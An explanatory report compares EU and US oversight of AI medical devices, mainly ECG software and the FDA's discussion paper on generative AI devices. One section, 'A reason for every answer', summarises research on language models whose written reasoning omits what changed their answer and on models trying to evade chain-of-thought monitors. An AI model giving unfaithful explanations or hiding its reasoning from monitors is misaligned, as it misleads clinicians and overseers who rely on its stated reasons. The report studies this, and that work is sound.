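Queen of Hearts reached European hospitals first. European users can read more about it for now because the company itself published the instructions and the FDA has not yet released its documents.

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed it | A notified body that the company chose | The FDA |
| Conditions for this type of device | None beyond the general requirements | Special controls, which later competitors must also meet |
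| Test results the public can read | Overall accuracy on 3,991 ECGs, in the company's instructions | None from the FDA so far; its summary should contain some |
| Reasons for the decision | Confidential | The FDA's summary, once it appears |
| Duty to explain each result | None now; Article 13 from August 2028, if the design changes significantly | Unknown until the FDA publishes the special controls |
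| Evidence after sale | Follow-up plan and regular safety reports, which the public does not see | Incident reports, many of them public, and anything the special controls add |

The public record of FDA reviews should grow. For Viz HCM, the FDA published subgroup results and its reasons for accepting the risks, so anyone could look for weaknesses in them. In Europe, outsiders cannot check a notified body's reasoning this way, because its report and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation stay confidential.

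European law requires makers of class III devices to write a public summary of safety and clinical performance, which the notified body checks. Powerful Medical has described PMcardio, its wider ECG app, as class IIb. If its heart-attack detector is in the same class, the company does not have to write this summary, even though a wrong answer could be fatal. Eudamed, the EU's device database, can show that a product has a certificate, but not the evidence behind it.

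The gap between US and European disclosure is wider when something goes wrong with a device. Almost everything known about the missed alerts from Zio AT comes from the FDA's inspection findings, warning letter and recall database. European authorities publish manufacturers' notices warning users of faults, but not incident reports or notified bodies' audit findings. A European hospital that wants to know how Queen of Hearts has performed since launch can ask Powerful Medical for the safety report, but the company may refuse.

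## Generative and general-purpose AI: which requirements carry over

Each device described so far takes one kind of recording and returns one kind of result. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes whatever a person types and writes a reply, which may change if the person asks again. Developers call it a foundation model because other companies can build many products on it. A single product might summarise a patient's record, comment on an ECG report and suggest a drug dose.

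The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is a discussion paper with 26 questions on how the agency should oversee these devices. The FDA took comments until 19 October. The paper is not policy or guidance, even in draft, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

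The paper covers only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, and it doesn't identify which generative products do. MedTech Dive reported that the glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative feature in 2024 that gives users wellness recommendations, and that the company said the feature needed no FDA submission.

### Two questions about risk

The FDA suggests placing each function of a product on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, it has four positions: giving information, directing the user towards an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis is how much harm would result from relying on a wrong output.

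Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit ranks high, even though the software only produces text. For software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

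The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it count as less directive. Because a conversation can begin with general information and end with instructions, the agency would also consider where it is likely to go. Functions that patients use might rank as riskier because patients are less able to check the answer.

According to the paper, as described in an August 2026 alert by the law firm WSGR, a signal-processing function that only provides information may still carry significant risk if users cannot tell whether its output is correct. An ECG warning of a weak heart fits this description, because cardiologists cannot see the sign in the trace.

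The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but objects that the FDA has given no criteria for placing a device on either. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and foundation-model companies, fears that two reviewers could place the same product differently and companies would design around the boundaries. It also opposes treating patient-facing software as riskier by default. Covington's lawyers similarly object that the FDA's paper does not connect the grid to the three existing device classes or specify how much evidence each part would require.

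### Testing software as medicine tests doctors

For software with too many possible inputs to test, the FDA is considering an approach similar to the way doctors are assessed. Examiners sample a medical student's knowledge and judgement rather than testing her on every case she will ever meet, supervisors watch her work, and she faces further checks during her career.

The first part is benchmarking, which means running the finished product through large sets of prepared cases. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a maker would choose according to the product's use and risk:

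| Group | What the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the product's purpose, even when a user tries to push it out; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculations such as doses; clear communication |
| Generalisability | Consistency over repeated runs and rewordings; performance in different groups of patients |
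| Agents only | Planning, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step |

Agents are systems that plan and carry out several steps, often with other software. The FDA asks whether they need extra oversight, since with each step people have fewer chances to intervene.

The second part is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five methods. They range from running the software on old patient records to a prospective study, which the FDA would not require in every case. Another is shadow deployment, in which the software runs in a working clinic but nobody there sees its output, as in the usual-care group of the EAGLE trial. Without a second group whose clinicians see the output, a shadow deployment would show how often the software is right but not how clinicians respond to it.

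The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability, and would rather test each clinical task a product is meant to perform. Experience with signal devices supports this approach, because an average over many tasks can hide a bad result on one of them, just as Viz HCM's overall sensitivity hid its weaker result in women. The two sides may be closer than they sound, because several of the FDA's elements are tasks. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, makes a more basic criticism. The FDA says that makers should set passing scores in advance but doesn't discuss how they should decide what a generative device is supposed to do, which should be the basis for those scores.

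### Less certainty before sale

In the most contested part of the paper, the FDA considers whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after launch. The maker might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after each change, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

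Innolitics, a company that prepares FDA submissions, has lobbied since 2024 for lighter evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted, and that any serious maker would monitor its product anyway. The American Hospital Association also called for "measurement and evaluation after deployment", according to 24x7, in comments that predate the paper. AdvaMed, the device industry's trade group, responded to an earlier FDA request with a letter, quoted by MedTech Dive, saying that "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring rules could harm both safety and innovation. Companies may therefore prefer the lighter evidence requirements to the monitoring meant to compensate for them. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar exchanges for other devices on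 paper but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

iRhythm's handling of Zio AT is a good reason for that reluctance, because the company received complaints about missed alerts for three years before it investigated the transmission limit.

Sampling can also miss rare dangerous answers. If clinicians review 300 randomly chosen conversations a month and find no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number reviewed). For a product that handles 100,000 conversations a month, that would mean up to about 1,000 dangerous answers. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, reviewers would need to read 30,000 conversations without finding a dangerous answer. A 300-patient study before launch has the same statistical weakness, but in a shadow deployment no patient receives a dangerous answer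 during the study.

Clinicians' groups have mostly asked for more oversight than the industry has. The American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its pathways for generative AI, while AdvaMed considered the agency's existing powers sufficient (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight shortly before the paper appeared (AMA). The paper then drew more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice (RAPS, *GenAI*).

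### Four assumptions behind the signal-device controls

The special controls for Viz HCM and its successors work because each device has one purpose, one kind of output, a fixed set of test cases and a known input. A general-purpose model lacks all four to different degrees.

Special controls and the 510(k) route both assume that a device has a set intended use, which a general-purpose model lacks. The FDA therefore judges each function separately and tests the finished product instead of the underlying foundation model. A maker can make this easier by narrowing what the product does. UpDoc's software, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses a language model to converse with the patient, but the model does not devise the treatment, which follows a fixed protocol.

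For a product that will discuss anything, the substitute is a test of whether it stays within its stated purpose. This is weaker protection than a signal device has by design, because users cannot get an ECG program to advise on chest pain by rephrasing a question. The FDA objected when iRhythm's advertising went beyond the stated purpose of Zio AT, but users can take a chatbot beyond its purpose without any advertising from the company.

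Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value can be calculated only when each output is either correct or incorrect. Some generative functions still produce such outputs, including advice on whether a patient needs emergency care. The FDA's concern about sending too few or too many people to hospital is a concern about sensitivity and specificity, and regulators could already require all three figures for this kind of advice. Suppose 10,000 people describe symptoms to a chatbot with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and 100 of them need emergency care. The chatbot sends 95 of the 100 to hospital and misses 5. It also sends 990 people who did not need to go, so only 9% of its warnings are correct.

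A treatment plan written in paragraphs is harder to evaluate because it can be partly right. For such outputs, the FDA suggests comparison with a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", as quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). This lacks the independent reference a heart scan provides, so if a panel shares a mistaken habit, software that copied it would score well. The median is also a modest standard, since about half of clinicians do better, but it makes sense where the alternative is no doctor. WSGR reports that the FDA asks whether to compare some devices with the care patients would otherwise get.

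Viz.ai's fixed test set included 291 patients with one disease, and its sensitivity estimate had a margin of about five percentage points either way. A product that discusses 200 diseases would need 58,200 such patients for the same precision on each, even without testing different wordings of a question. Makers will have to test a sample of cases, which will leave some diseases almost untested.

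A company that builds on someone else's foundation model may not know what data the model was trained on, so it cannot show that its test data had no part in development, as the Viz HCM controls require. The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks may have leaked into training data. Independent organisations could address this by holding secret test sets, an option on which the FDA has invited comments.

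Sensitivity alone doesn't show whether a program gives consistent answers. If two programs each detect 90% of heart attacks, one might miss the same 10 heart attack patients in every 100 on every run. The other might have a 90% chance of catching any given patient on each run, so a doctor who ran it twice would get conflicting answers for about 18 heart attack patients in 100. A regulator would need results from repeated runs to tell the programs apart, and the FDA's list of elements includes those results.

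**Known inputs.** A signal device can reject a poor recording, as Anumana's software does, but software has no comparable way to measure the quality of text. A patient may forget to mention a drug or describe crushing chest pain as indigestion, and the sentence will look normal. Makers can test with reworded questions, different dialects and long conversations, and can check whether the software asks for missing information. However, it is far harder to verify that software reliably asks good questions than that it rejects bad ECGs.

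When another company runs a device's model, that company may also change it after authorisation without involving the device maker. A change control plan may not cover this, because generative products may change in ways that are difficult to specify beforehand, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out. The device maker can ask its supplier to keep one version available and can rerun its tests whenever the supplier changes anything. It is still in a worse position than iRhythm was in 2019, because iRhythm knew it had altered its own algorithm and the device maker may not know that its supplier has changed the model.

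The FDA's proposed remedy is a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer would describe the model's architecture, training data and known failures, and promise to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file without seeing its contents. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a gel capsule maker who discloses the ingredients to the FDA but not to the drug company. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. It would help reviewers, but doctors would learn nothing from it. The FDA itself recognises that developers have little incentive to submit one.

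### A reason for every answer

For signal devices, accuracy figures served much of the purpose that people expect explanations to serve. If nobody can give a doctor an accuracy figure for the kind of question she asks a chatbot, she has a greater need for an explanation. But language models readily generate explanations on request, for wrong answers as well as right ones.

None of the discussion paper's ten elements, as Innolitics describes them, tests whether the reasons a device gives are the ones that produced its answer. The closest are the tests for admitting uncertainty and for communication, which include whether users over-rely on the product. Hall Render lists "limited transparency into underlying models" among the risks the FDA identified, but that risk concerns what device makers and reviewers know about the model.

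Researchers outside medicine have tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what determined its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning written before the answer mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. In the other cases, the model gave a plausible argument that left out the hint.

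*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how a model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the sum, and another computed its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the one.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to medicine. It altered one fact at a time in a question, measured how much the model's answer changed, and compared the facts that affected the answer with those the model's explanation had presented as important. On medical questions, it found explanations that were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

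The opposing evidence comes from harder problems. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that only justifies the answer. When they made a task too difficult to solve without written steps, the steps revealed what the model was doing, and models could hide it only with considerable help. Calculating a dose from weight and kidney function probably involves the first kind of reasoning, and explaining a diagnosis recognised at once probably involves the second. These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

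A doctor often does not need a true account of how the model reached its output. If the software recommends a drug and cites a passage in a guideline, she can read the passage and check that the patient fits it. The US exemption for decision-support software depends on this kind of review. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also considers, in its discussion paper, whether users know enough to evaluate an output independently. However, a model that has reached the wrong diagnosis can cite three real findings that support it and leave out a fourth that does not, much as a heat map can highlight a raised ST segment in a healthy patient.

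Regulators could ask makers to run the hint experiment on their own products, which is easy when the input is text. The maker would add a sentence to each of 1,000 patient descriptions saying that the referring doctor suspects anxiety. If 80 answers changed and only 20 of the new explanations mentioned the referring doctor, hospitals would know how far to trust the stated reasons. They would also know that the referring doctor's opinion can change the product's answer, which is arguably more useful. A separate experiment that included wrong answers would be needed to find out whether clinicians who read the reasons make better decisions.

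### Rules for the models themselves

Two sets of rules already apply to developers of general-purpose models, whatever anyone builds on the models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

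| | FDA rules for a signal device | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Labelling for users; description of the algorithm for the FDA | Technical file for regulators; information for companies that build on the model | Public safety framework; public report with each new model |
| Evaluation | Accuracy for the stated purpose | For the most capable models, large-scale risks such as weapons and loss of control | Catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people |
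| Incident reports | 30 days after learning of a death or serious injury | For the most capable models, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Reasons for individual results | Not required for the types with published controls | Not required | Not required |

The rules for models and the rules for devices address different failures. A chatbot that wrongly reassured one in every thousand heart-attack patients could cause far more than 50 deaths without any single incident that SB 53 covers. A developer can also meet the evaluation duties in both columns without measuring how well its model handles chest pain.

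The European documentation duty is the most useful part of either the European or the American rules for a device maker. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones, must give companies that build on them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. The FDA's file would be voluntary and go only to the agency, so a company that makes the same product for both markets may learn more about its supplier through European law than through American law.
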